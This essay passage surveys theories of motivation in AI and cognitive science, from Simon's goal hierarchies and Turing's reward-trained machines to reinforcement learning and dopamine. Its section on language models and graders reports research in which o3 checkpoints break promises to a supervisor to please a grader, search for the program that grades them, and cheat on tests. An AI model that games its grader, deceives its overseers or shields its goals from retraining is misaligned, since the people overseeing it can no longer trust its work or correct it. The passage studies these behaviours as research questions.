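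At first he set a lower standard for chess. Someone who says that a strange object is playing chess needs a systematic way to pick out its inputs and outputs and a reliable way to translate the outputs into moves. A skeptic can then play against it, and if the moves keep making sense, the skeptic has no reason left for doubt. Deep Blue easily meets this standard.

In his later work, Haugeland requires more of a player. As *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains, a player must be able to recognize and move the pieces, and to tell whether what happens on the board meets the standards that make them rooks and bishops. The player must also be committed to those standards. If a knight moves along a diagonal, people who are playing chess stop, find out what went wrong and correct it, or else give up the game. Two people who ignored the move and carried on would not be playing chess.

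On this account, a chess computer does not play chess in the full sense. It may reject an illegal move, but only because somebody wrote a legality test into the program. If a programmer deleted the test, the computer would accept a knight that slides like a bishop and go on calculating.

Haugeland described the same difference more generally in a 2006 interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis). People can refuse to follow a rule, he said, whereas a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. He considered the reply that someone who refuses out of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule, and called it "absurd, and even vile." But he gave no reason why a fixed ranking of rules couldn't produce the same refusals.

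His example of the scientist is more helpful. Scientists risk being wrong, because an experiment can conflict with a theory. Someone who noticed the conflict and didn't mind it couldn't be a scientist. The effort to resolve such conflicts drives research, and sometimes it means giving up the theory.

A program can easily detect a contradiction, but a scientist is also unable to ignore one. Yet that sounds much like a fact about what controls the scientist's attention, and Simon had already tried to explain how a program could control attention.

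### Simon's hierarchy of goals

Simon wrote that he was discussing human behavior, not the capabilities of computers. But his theory takes the form of a program design, so it can also serve as instructions for building the program.

Simon started from the claim that people can attend to very little at a time. In a tenth of a second, roughly the time a simple reflex takes, mental processes affect only about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words. He also argued that if many processes ran at once and depended on each other, they would need a coordinator that worked step by step. A person's needs therefore compete for attention. Simon used "motivation" to mean whatever controls attention at a given time.

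The simplest way to organize such a system is as a hierarchy of goals. To walk to the 1400 block, the system repeats two smaller programs, one for walking a block and one for crossing an intersection. To walk a block, it steps with the left foot, steps with the right, and checks whether it has reached the end of the block. It keeps track of where it is at every level of the hierarchy, and each step contributes to the top-level goal of reaching the 1400 block.

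A goal also needs a way to end, or the system would never get to the next one. Simon listed four:

| How the goal ends | Simon's name | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| It has been achieved | Aspiration achievement | The player finds a move that leads to checkmate |
| The result is good enough | Satisficing | The player finds a move that wins at least a pawn |
| Time has run out | Impatience | After ten minutes, the player takes the best move so far |
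| The methods have run out | Discouragement | The player has tried every sacrifice and none works |

"Impatience" and "discouragement" are names for feelings, but the program needs only a clock and a list with nothing left on it.

This system still looks single-minded, so Simon added two ways to serve several goals. One is a queue, in which a new goal waits until the current one ends. A queue works if the goals together take only a small part of the available time and the system detects each need well before it becomes critical. For needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, a timetable can do the same job.

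The other way is to combine several criteria into one goal. Simon's example is a hungry gentleman who will eat roast beef, provided that somebody has bought it legally and cooked it, with a knife and fork and in a dinner jacket. Simon saw no need to single out one of these conditions as *the* goal, since we could just as well say that the gentleman wants to dine in his jacket. The chess programs Simon had worked on already combined criteria this way, looking for moves that protected pieces, controlled the center and restricted the opponent. He thought programs seemed single-minded largely because people had given them so few criteria, and he saw no reason a chess program couldn't have aesthetic ones.

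This is a fair answer to Neisser's point about multiple motives, at least in principle. But existing chess programs are weaker evidence for it than Simon suggests, because controlling the center is only a means of winning. Neisser was thinking of people who want both to win and to be liked, with neither goal serving as a means to the other.

### Interruption as emotion

Some needs, such as avoiding an oncoming truck, are too urgent to wait in a queue. Simon therefore added a process that monitors for urgent needs while the main program runs and can interrupt it. The system may later resume the interrupted task or abandon it. Interruptions can come from outside events, such as a loud noise, from bodily needs, or from memory, as when someone suddenly recalls a danger.

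Simon proposed handling bodily needs with *drives* that grow with time and interrupt the program's current activity when they reach a threshold. Suppose a robot's thirst rises by 2 an hour and its hunger by 1. Both start at zero and interrupt at 6. Drinking takes almost no time and returns thirst to zero.

| Hour | Thirst | Hunger | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Starts work |
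| 3 | 6 | 3 | Stops to drink, then returns to work |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | Stops, with both needs urgent |

Thirst interrupts the robot after three hours and hunger after six. By then it is thirsty again, and the thresholds don't determine which need it should deal with first, so it would need another rule.

The thresholds also have to suit the robot's surroundings. If either need is fatal at 10, an interruption at 6 leaves two hours to find water and four to find food. If water is usually three hours away, the robot will die unless thirst interrupts it by the time it reaches 4. Simon similarly argued that an animal's hunger has to suit both how much food its body can store and how long it takes to find more.

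Simon identified this interruption mechanism with emotion. A sudden loud noise replaces a person's current goals with new ones, rouses the body and produces a feeling. His theory deals with the change of goals and largely ignores the other effects. He thought the interruption caused the bodily arousal rather than the other way round, because animals still behave emotionally after surgery has cut much of the connection between the brain and the nerves that control arousal.

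The theory explains some familiar facts. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced cyclist can talk while balancing, with less interruption and emotion. Other people are the least predictable part of most people's surroundings, so dealing with them is especially emotional, though less so for a salesman who has learned what customers tend to do. Interruption usually helps, but an alarm that never stops can keep someone from responding to it and leave their behavior disorganized.

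Simon admitted that his theory probably didn't cover the intense emotion people can feel when listening to music, since the music need not interrupt anything. That gap is significant for anyone who agrees with Hofstadter that emotional depth sets music apart from chess. Simon nevertheless said that his expanded system would meet Neisser's objection about feelings. It does so only if a feeling matters solely for its effect on attention, because a system could have every interruption Simon described and still feel nothing.

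### What motivation does for learning

Simon's account of learning bears on whether a machine needs to want anything to become skilful. Psychologists in the 1930s and 1940s argued about whether animals learn things unrelated to their current goals. Edward Tolman's side thought they did, Clark Hull's side thought they didn't, and Simon agreed with Tolman, with qualifications.

His account has two stages. Motivation determines which goals are active, and the active goals determine what the animal attends to. The animal then learns from *knowledge of results*, meaning that it finds out what happened after it acted. Motivation affects learning only by directing attention. Reward and punishment can put a new goal in place, and they can tell the animal how things turned out, but Simon denied that learning requires either of them. (Reinforcement learning, by contrast, makes reward the teacher.)

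Simon's account predicts that a hungry rat looking for food should also learn where in the maze it gets a shock, because the shock interrupts its search. A hungrier rat should learn less about the shock, since it is harder to distract. An animal with no pressing needs may learn about anything that catches its attention. Simon thought the experiments, though chaotic, broadly fit these predictions. Animals learned without obvious reward or punishment mainly when they had no strong, unrelated drive, and punishment was often as informative as reward.

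He also gave the example of a chess novice who learns to protect pieces as well as attack, and so starts to notice the opponent's threats. On this view, wanting to win keeps people at the board and makes them look at the right things, but they learn to protect a rook by seeing what happens when it is unprotected. A programmer who wants a machine to learn chess could therefore replace the desire to win with anything that keeps the machine's attention on the game. AlphaZero's designers hardly needed a substitute, because the program had nothing else to attend to.

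But this explains only how motives affect learning. Neisser had also objected that human thought belongs to a process of growth, and people's motives change as they grow. Simon left growth and development to another paper.

### Later programs with several motives

The robot that is hungry and thirsty at once needs a way to compare motives. In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) worked out what that might involve. They started from the claim that people have several independent motives, so deriving every goal from a single top-level goal cannot explain human behavior.

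In their design, each new motive gets a quick, rough score called *insistence*, which estimates how important and urgent it is. A filter blocks motives whose insistence is too low. Its threshold can change, so the filter can protect an important task from minor distractions, though it sometimes makes mistakes. The system can then assess the motives that get through more carefully, considering their importance, their urgency, what pursuing them would require, and whether now is a good time to act on them.

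Even urgency is more complicated than one rising number. At a quarter to five, someone who wants to catch the five o'clock train has 15 minutes, after which the goal is worthless. If a student loses five points for each day an essay is late, handing it in late is still worth something. Planting seeds becomes urgent, then pointless, then urgent again the next year.

Beaudoin and Sloman also denied that a single scale can rank all of a person's motives. Someone may know which of two plans is better for their health and which is better for their friendships, yet have no rate for trading one against the other. If there were one scale, a person who preferred A to B and B to C would always prefer A to C, and Beaudoin and Sloman say that people don't. If they are right, human motivation is quite unlike Shannon's evaluation function, which produces a single total. The designer of a program without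 a common scale still has to decide what it does when health and friendship conflict.

They proposed to test the design in a simulated nursery. A robot nursemaid, which can't move, looks after robot babies by sending instructions to simpler robot nannies. The babies may fall into ditches, run out of battery power, fall ill or hit one another when an area gets crowded. Most nannies can carry only one baby, and the infirmary works more slowly with more than three. The nursemaid gets more alarms than it can handle. It must also notice when a goal no longer makes sense, such as rescuing a baby that has just died.

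Beaudoin was still implementing the model in 1991. In 1997 Ian Wright and Sloman described MINDER1, a simplified working version in which motives could repeatedly break through the filter and disturb whatever the program was doing. They compared this to a primitive form of emotion.

The nursery is a better test of managing many alarms than of handling independent motives, because most of the nursemaid's goals serve its main one, keeping as many babies as possible safe and well. Giving the nursemaid a goal unrelated to the babies, such as finishing a crossword, would have tested independent motives better.

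The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner included a wider range of needs in his PSI theory, which he and his colleagues turned into programs in the 1990s. He pictured each need as a tank that gradually empties. Some tanks represent water or energy, and others represent competence, certainty about what will happen and acceptance by others. A motive's strength depends on the size of the need and the chance of satisfying it.

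That lets the robot choose at hour six. If it is sure to find water but has only a 50% chance of finding food, thirst has a strength of 6 and hunger a strength of 3, so it goes to drink. With this rule alone, the robot would leave for food as soon as thirst fell below 3, and it might turn back for water soon afterwards. Dörner's theory prevents this by giving the current motive an advantage. With an advantage of 2, the robot keeps drinking until thirst falls below 1.

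In PSI, emotions are settings that affect everything the program does. When its needs are pressing, for example, it examines its surroundings in less detail and acts sooner. Dörner's group had the program control a robot on a simulated island and compared its behavior with that of people playing the same game. From 2003, the AI researcher Joscha Bach rebuilt and extended the theory in MicroPsi, a software framework for building agents with needs like PSI's.

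Ron Sun's CLARION, another general model of the mind, separates drives from the explicit goals they produce. The drives include hunger and avoiding danger, but also belonging, recognition and fairness. A drive gets stronger when the need is greater and when something relevant is nearby, so the same hunger has more effect in front of a bakery. In 2009 Nicholas Wilson, Sun and Robert Mathews used CLARION to simulate why people perform worse under pressure. Anxiety about a bad outcome made the model rely less on deliberate reasoning and more on automatic responses.

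In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020), the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly bases a design on the brain. He divides a goal into an outcome (such as getting water), a plan for reaching it, and an estimate of whether it is worth the effort. Different areas at the front of the brain specialize in these parts and influence one another until they settle on a combination that fits together.

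O'Reilly and his colleagues built a simulated rat called Emery that works this way. Emery searches a maze with four places, which offer meat, water, sugar and vegetables. Each place may turn out to have something bad, such as rotten meat or bitter vegetables. On every run Emery lacks two things, such as water and the vitamins in vegetables. Its simulated brain areas settle on one target, and progress toward it produces bursts of simulated dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning.

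The model shows that several influences can together determine one goal without a programmer ranking every combination in advance. O'Reilly thinks it still leaves out a lot. People are cautious about choosing a goal but reluctant to drop one once they have started, which may be why they put off a tax return but can't stop playing a video game. He wants models to have something like frustration when somebody blocks their goals, and sees no theoretical reason why they couldn't.

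The questions he lists as unanswered include how the brain decides that it has achieved a goal. A hungry animal might count the first taste of food as success, or only the last bite. Simon had made the ending of goals central to his theory 53 years earlier, but a program can only "stop when achieved" if somebody specifies what counts as achieving the goal.

### A motive or a description of one

These programs show that people can write much of the control structure of motivation directly into a program. A program can have several needs, rank them, drop one goal for another and get stuck when too many alarms go off. It is less clear whether a robot with a thirst value of 6 has a motive or merely contains a description of one.

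A description such as "the robot is thirsty" could sit in a file forever without affecting the robot, whereas the number 6 stops its work and sends it to look for water. The number is part of a real motive, in the sense of motivation that implies no feeling. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, as people sometimes object, but a simulated calculator really does add, and controlling behavior seems more like adding than like raining.

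Calling the number "thirst" is still a problem. In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later defended Deep Blue, complained that AI researchers would name part of a program UNDERSTAND and then credit it with understanding. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. If the robot's motive is called G0034, the robot still has a motive to stop work every three hours and go to a particular place, but the name no longer suggests that it suffers or needs water.

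A robot's motive to seek water would be thirst if it were connected with a need for water. In a simulation, the designer writes that connection too. If deleting one line of code would let the robot ignore water forever without harm, its need exists only because of that line. An animal will die without water regardless of what anyone has written, so some researchers look to self-maintaining bodies as a source of motives.

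A motive can belong to a machine even if someone else wrote it. People don't choose to get thirsty, but their thirst is still their own. A better reason to doubt that these programs have motives of their own is that they have no attitude to the ones they were given. If a programmer raised the robot's threshold for thirst to a million, nothing in the robot would object. A person might gladly give up thirst if they no longer needed water, but most parents would refuse a pill that stopped them loving their children. Haugeland's talk of caring about who one is fits parents' love for their children much better than it fits thirst.

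A programmer could write something for that too, such as a drive to prevent changes to certain other drives. Haugeland would presumably say this was one more rule the machine couldn't refuse. But he usually explained caring by what people do, such as insisting that a move is illegal or struggling with a failed theory. He also granted that if a robot seemed ambitious, embarrassed and offended at the right times, it would be very hard to insist that it was just unfeeling metal. If caring consists of such patterns, writing it into a program is a difficult engineering problem. If caring is something more, no behavior could show that a machine had it, and Haugeland's examples don't show that people have it either.

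Language models make that choice harder to avoid. Haugeland thought it more promising to argue that computers would never act as if they had common sense than that they might do so and still be hollow. One of his test sentences was "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Lemelin reports that ChatGPT correctly took "it" to mean the raincoat. He accepts that current models appear to meet all of Haugeland's conditions for understanding except caring, but still thinks they don't understand without it. Anyone who agrees must accept that a system can get the answer right without caring, and then explain what understanding adds.

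Neisser's point about growth is harder for programs of this kind to meet. In Simon's hierarchy, a smaller goal lasts only as long as the larger one it serves. But many children who learned chess to please a grandfather would keep playing after he died, because they had come to love the game. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport gave the name functional autonomy to this kind of change, in which a means becomes an end.

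A programmer could add a rule that turns a frequently used means into a lasting goal. But the child also spent years walking to the grandfather's house and setting up the pieces, and didn't come to love either. The rule would have to pick out chess, and the programmer can't write it to do that in advance without knowing what the child will discover in the game. O'Reilly points out that many models begin with a limited list of possible goals, while people keep inventing new ones. For him, "the ultimate challenge" is to explain how a new pattern of brain activity comes to motivate someone.

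## Learning from reward

The mathematician Alan Turing thought a machine could get much of its organization from a teacher, as a child does. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he suggested that an infant's cortex is an "unorganized machine" that education gradually organizes. He then described machines that a teacher could train with signals for pleasure and pain.

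One of them starts with an incomplete table of instructions:

1. When the machine meets a situation that its table doesn't cover, it picks an action at random and enters it in the table provisionally.
2. If the teacher sends a pain signal, the machine erases every provisional entry.
3. If the teacher sends a pleasure signal, it makes them all permanent.

Turing worked through an example on paper until the machine was organized much like the ACE, a computer he had designed. He found the result a little disappointing, because his method was not much like teaching a child. He had to watch the machine for thousands of steps to work out which situation it was in.

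In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to write an adult's mind. A reward would make the events that led up to it more likely to happen again, and a punishment would make the events that led up to it less likely to. He pointed out that defining reward and punishment this way doesn't assume the machine feels anything.

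Turing thought that reward and punishment could be only part of teaching a machine, because each reward or punishment carries little information. He gave the example of a child who had to discover the words of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing and was hit for every wrong guess. The child would be very sore by the end. He therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine orders in some language as well.

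His 1948 machine also had trouble assigning blame. A pain signal erased all the provisional entries, including any good ones.

### Learning from prediction errors

Modern reinforcement learning assigns blame by comparing predictions. Suppose a robot has to go from the hall through the kitchen to its charger. At each moment it is in some *state*, such as being in the hall, and it takes an *action*, such as going through a door. Its designer gives it a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for everything else. The *value* of a state, written V, is the program's estimate of the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less.

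After each step, the program calculates a *prediction error*:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, and γ determines how much the robot discounts future rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts 90% as much. Suppose the robot gets no reward for a step that takes it from a state it values at 0.5 to one it values at 0.8. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.22. The robot's prospects are better than it predicted, so it raises its estimate for the earlier state. With a learning rate of 0.1, it adds a tenth of the error, which brings the estimate to 0.522.

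The program also becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a positive error and less likely to repeat those that led to a negative error. It can therefore learn from a single good step in a run that ends badly. Samuel's checkers program used a similar principle, comparing its earlier scores with later ones.

Repeated runs spread value backward from the charger. If both rooms start at zero and the learning rate is 0.5, the estimates change like this:

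| Run | Value of the hall | Value of the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The robot learns to head for the kitchen even though it never gets a reward there. It learned this goal as a means to the one its designer wrote, much as AlphaZero learned from self-play to protect its king.

This isn't yet the kind of growth Neisser had in mind. If somebody removes the charger, every visit to the kitchen produces a negative error, and the kitchen's value falls by half each time, from 0.88 to 0.44 and then 0.22. A child who keeps playing chess after the grandfather's death, by contrast, still values the game when the original reward is gone. By itself, the formula explains how a means acquires value, but not how it keeps that value once it no longer leads to a reward.

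### Dopamine

In 1997 the neuroscientists Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in *Science* that brains use a similar error. Schultz had recorded the activity of individual cells in monkeys' brains while the animals received drops of juice. The cells release dopamine, and their firing closely matched what the formula predicts:

| What happened | Prediction error | Dopamine cells |
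|---|---|---|
| Juice came without warning | Positive | Fired in a burst |
| A familiar signal came, then juice | Positive at the signal, about zero at the juice | Fired in a burst at the signal but not at the juice |
| A familiar signal came, but no juice | Negative when the juice was due | Fired less than usual when the juice was due |

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) stress in *Scalar reward is not enough* that dopamine is an error signal rather than the brain's reward, as popular accounts often call it, since a reward that the animal fully expects releases no dopamine.

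Schultz's recordings showed only that the firing matched the error. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues found better evidence that dopamine causes learning. They worked with rats that had already learned that one signal meant sugar. Normally, if a second signal is added, rats learn little about it, because the sugar no longer surprises them. When the researchers activated the dopamine cells as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second signal.

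Later findings have complicated the theory, including two that *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) draws on. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that some dopamine cells in mice respond as if a large reward were expected and others as if a small one were, so together they may represent a range of possible outcomes instead of a single average. In 2021 Marta Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reported that dopamine tracked prediction errors in mice doing one task, but that artificially changing it did not alter what the mice chose next. The mice seemed to be working out which state the task was in, without relying on dopamine to adjust their habits. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues disputed the formula itself in 2022, arguing that dopamine better fits a rule in which animals look back from a reward to find its cause.

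Dopamine also affects what an animal wants at the time. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain areas would not eat on their own, though their facial expressions still showed a liking for sugar. If dopamine only adjusted predictions for next time, its loss would not explain why the rats stopped seeking food.

Simon thought that motivation affects learning only by steering attention, and that animals learn by finding out what happens. A 1929 experiment by Hugh Blodgett supports him. Blodgett let hungry rats wander through a maze for several days with no food at the end. They seemed to learn little, but soon after he introduced food, they made about as few mistakes as rats that had found food every day. They had learned the maze without a reward and used that knowledge once there was food to reach.

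Reinforcement learning can account for those rats' behavior. A program can build a model of which door leads where, as a rat might, and use reward only to decide where to go. But Steinberg's experiment suggests that an unexpected reward can also cause learning directly. Simon was right that learning doesn't require reward, but he probably underestimated its role in the learning that does involve it.

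### Whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that learning to maximize a single number, the reward, could produce everything that people call intelligence. In their example, a squirrel that tries to keep its hunger down has to recognize good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places and deceive rivals who might steal them. It needs no separate goals for perception, memory or social skill. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to learn to persuade children to make less mess.

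Silver and colleagues claim that many abilities arise as by-products of pursuing a simple reward, if the environment is rich enough to require them. This goes further than the truism that you can train nearly any behavior by rewarding exactly that behavior. They think the choice of reward may matter little, because a squirrel that minimized pain or maximized its survival time would need many of the same abilities.

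The main example of success in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, which was rewarded for winning and learned new openings and when to play safe. AlphaZero also illustrates why the paper emphasizes the environment so heavily. Chess never required it to bluff or to remember where it had left something, so it learned to do neither. Anyone who accepts the paper's hypothesis therefore has a reason to reject the claim that mastering chess shows general intelligence, because a bounded domain develops only the abilities it demands.

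TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objected that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless. That is a fair objection to the claim that intelligence "can be understood as" serving reward, since one can usually invent a reward that fits a behavior afterwards. The prediction about building intelligence is easier to test. Someone could reward an untrained system for something simple in a rich environment and see whether it learned to talk. Nobody has yet produced fluent human language that way, and the machines that can talk learned mainly by predicting what people had written. One could call a correct prediction a reward, but that would mean rewarding the very behavior one wanted, which makes the hypothesis trivially true.

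Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces the hypothesis to the economic view of people as maximizers of gain and to radical behaviorism, which explains behavior by its history of reward and punishment. These origins don't refute the hypothesis. But behaviorists had difficulty explaining Blodgett's rats, which show that an animal can learn things before any reward makes them useful.

Vamplew and colleagues make a more specific objection. They accept that maximizing reward can explain a good deal, including how an agent learns and imitates, but deny that a single number is enough for everything. Suppose someone is choosing between three plans:

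| Plan | Benefit to health | Benefit to friendships |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

A person who wants some of each benefit will choose C, but a program that adds the two benefits will never choose it, whatever weights its designer gives them. With equal weights, A and B each score 5 and C scores 4, and any other weights raise either A or B above 5.

However, a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the reward were the lower of the two benefits, C would win with 4. Vamplew and colleagues answer that no single number can represent some preferences, such as always putting safety first and considering speed only to break ties. This is mathematically correct, but a designer can often get close enough with a very large weight, as Shannon did when he gave the king 200 points.

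Their point about changing needs is more persuasive. A program that receives only its total reward can't determine how much came from food and how much from water, so it has to learn again when it becomes thirsty instead of hungry. If it tracks the two separately, it can adjust at once. Brains seem to do something similar, since activity in an area at the front of the brain reflects a higher value for food when an animal is hungry. Silver and colleagues could reply that the animal's body counts as part of its environment, so a single reward can depend on how hungry it is. But then somebody has to specify how the reward changes with each need, and that specification contains much of the animal's motivation.

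The disagreement also concerns what sort of intelligence reward would produce. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more pebbles, it might learn about tides, invent machines and found a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. They would give a machine several goals, including safety, and let people review how it trades them off. The pebble collector might have every ability on Silver's list and still lack what Neisser found missing in programs, since it could make friends only as a way to get help collecting pebbles.

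By 2025, language models had become the most general AI systems by learning from human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that this approach was reaching its limits, because a system that learns from people's existing knowledge has trouble going beyond it. They expected future agents to learn mostly from their own actions over months or years, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, rather than on a person's opinion of an answer.

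Silver and Sutton also propose letting users shape an agent's reward, so that the designer doesn't have to fix it in advance. A user might ask an agent to improve their fitness, and a neural network would turn that request into a reward based on their heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user was unhappy with the results, the network would adjust the reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could correct a bad reward this way before an agent turned the whole planet into paperclips. This partly answers Vamplew's worry about fixing a single goal in advance, but it depends on the user noticing the problem and on the agent not learning to keep the user happy by hiding it.

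### Whether a learned goal belongs to the learner

Researchers routinely call reinforcement learning systems agents. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that the name is justified. He contrasted these systems with programs that learn from examples labelled with the right answers, such as a program that labels photographs. That program learns to give a better answer for each photograph, but its answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. A reinforcement learning system learns to act for the sake of later effects, as when AlphaZero gives up a piece because of the position it can reach several moves later.

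In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, published a year later, Butlin added that some of these systems may act for reasons, namely those that use a model of their environment to search ahead. A robot without a model goes to the kitchen because the kitchen has a high value, so if somebody moves its charger, it has to make several unrewarded trips before it stops. A robot with a model could represent the kitchen as the way to the charger, and change its route as soon as it learned that the charger had been moved.

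This is a modest kind of agency that requires no feeling. It also leaves open whether the goals are the agent's own, since a designer wrote the reward. But the goal a system learns may differ from the one its designer had in mind. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that learned to play a video game with a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it, skilfully avoiding obstacles on its way to the end.

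The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but it learned to go right instead. This mismatch alone doesn't make going right the agent's own goal in any deep sense, since a mistake in a spreadsheet isn't what its author wanted either. Unlike the spreadsheet, though, the agent adjusted its actions to reach a particular outcome. Reward had shaped this goal, but the goal was not to get reward, and nobody had chosen it for the agent.

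### Language models and their graders

Turing's machine began its education with gaps in its table that it could fill only at random. Language models, by contrast, have already learned to predict text written by people who wanted things before their training by reward begins. To continue a story about a jealous brother, a model has to predict what jealousy makes people do. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses the word "motivations" for the high-level features that a model uses to simulate characters, without claiming that the model feels anything. Training by reward can then strengthen whichever of these features tend to produce high scores.

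Models with quite different motivations can pass the same tests and get the same score. One may fix a program as a conscientious engineer would, while another may try to satisfy whatever its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, is likely to check.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. To measure this, they changed those beliefs:

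1. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and other documents in which the grader rewards one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, so that it would take them as true.
3. They trained another copy on documents in which the two authorities had swapped preferences.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how differently they behaved.

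The opposing authority is necessary because a model that learned only what the grader liked might reasonably infer that users liked it too. The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the instructions, since a model might recognize the test and choose the answer that made it look good. They also tried the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

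They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor something and could finish its work only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
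|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases. It also tended to do so in choices that hardly matter, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests raised the average effect of the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

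These results don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The increase also varied from test to test and may not happen in every model. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. One small replication on a different model can't overturn the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that training by reward always produces reward-seeking.

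Variety in training may help explain when reward-seeking appears. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

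A simple calculation shows why that is plausible. Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts. If they cover ten tasks, it has 1,000 attempts to learn a good method for each, but if they cover 1,000 tasks, it has only ten. In both cases, it can use all 10,000 attempts to get better at working out what the grader will check, so this habit has a bigger advantage over task-specific methods when the tasks are varied. The same is true of honest habits such as reading the instructions carefully. Variety therefore favors reward-seeking only if thinking about the grader increases reward more than those habits do, which is most likely when the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit.

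If an agent has learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, moving the coin around during training would teach it that the coin matters. Varied training won't necessarily correct a model that aims for a high score from the grader, since such a model can adapt to each new task and still score well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several related motivations that training could favor, such as aiming for the reward on a single action instead of a whole task, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

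### A habit or a motive

A model can learn to do things that earn high rewards without having any notion of reward, as the robot without a model could learn its way to the kitchen. But when the late version of o3 held a different belief about the grader, the rate at which it broke its promise changed from 87% to 9%. If it had merely acquired a habit of finishing tasks, the rate should have stayed about the same. When a person's behavior changes with their beliefs in this way, people explain it by a motive rather than a habit. For example, someone who wants bread will go elsewhere after hearing that their usual shop has closed, instead of setting off for it out of habit.

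The tendency also works much like motivation, in the sense of the word that doesn't imply feeling. It led the model to put one goal above the other when finishing the task conflicted with honesty, and it could direct the model's attention, since some versions of o3 searched for the program that would grade them. McDermott's complaint about flattering names has little force here, because the evidence would be the same if the researchers had called the tendency G0034.

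Højmark and colleagues measured this motive mainly in programming tasks and treat it as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, so the same model might pay no attention to graders in ordinary conversation. It can still count as a motive, since many people are ambitious at work but not at home.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as protecting its other goals from further training. The model would make the same choices in either case while it believed that a grader was watching, but its choices should differ once it believes that nobody will ever grade it again. If it pursued approval only as a means, it would then have no more reason to seek it. If it pursued approval for its own sake, it might keep trying to please a grader that wasn't there.

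## Curiosity, evolution and bodily need as sources of motivation

A grader's score and a point for reaching a charger both require someone to decide in advance what counts as success at that task, but a child will take a radio apart without anyone doing so. To avoid writing a reward by hand for each task, researchers have tried rewarding learning itself, letting rewards evolve, and deriving rewards from the needs of a body.

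### A reward for being wrong

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple. To score the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, swing across on a rope, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to a key. A bad fall loses a life. A program that learns from the score starts by acting at random. If reaching the key took 20 correct choices, each among eight possible actions, random play would succeed about once in a billion billion attempts. Until it succeeds, the score doesn't change and the program has nothing to learn from. In 2015 DeepMind's program DQN matched a professional games tester at many Atari games but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

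People get through the room partly because they want to see what is in the next one. *Intrinsic motivation*, a reward that a system generates for itself, is meant to have the same effect on programs. An early version was AM, a 1976 mathematics program for which Douglas Lenat wrote rules about what makes an idea interesting. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace the more general approach to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced a "facsimile of curiosity" for reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. His program predicted what it would observe next and was rewarded in proportion to its error. It therefore went wherever its predictions were bad, then moved on as they improved and the reward shrank.

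In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues made this work with video games. Predicting every dot on the screen would waste effort on drifting clouds, so their program first learned what to ignore:

1. It turns each picture into a short list of numbers.
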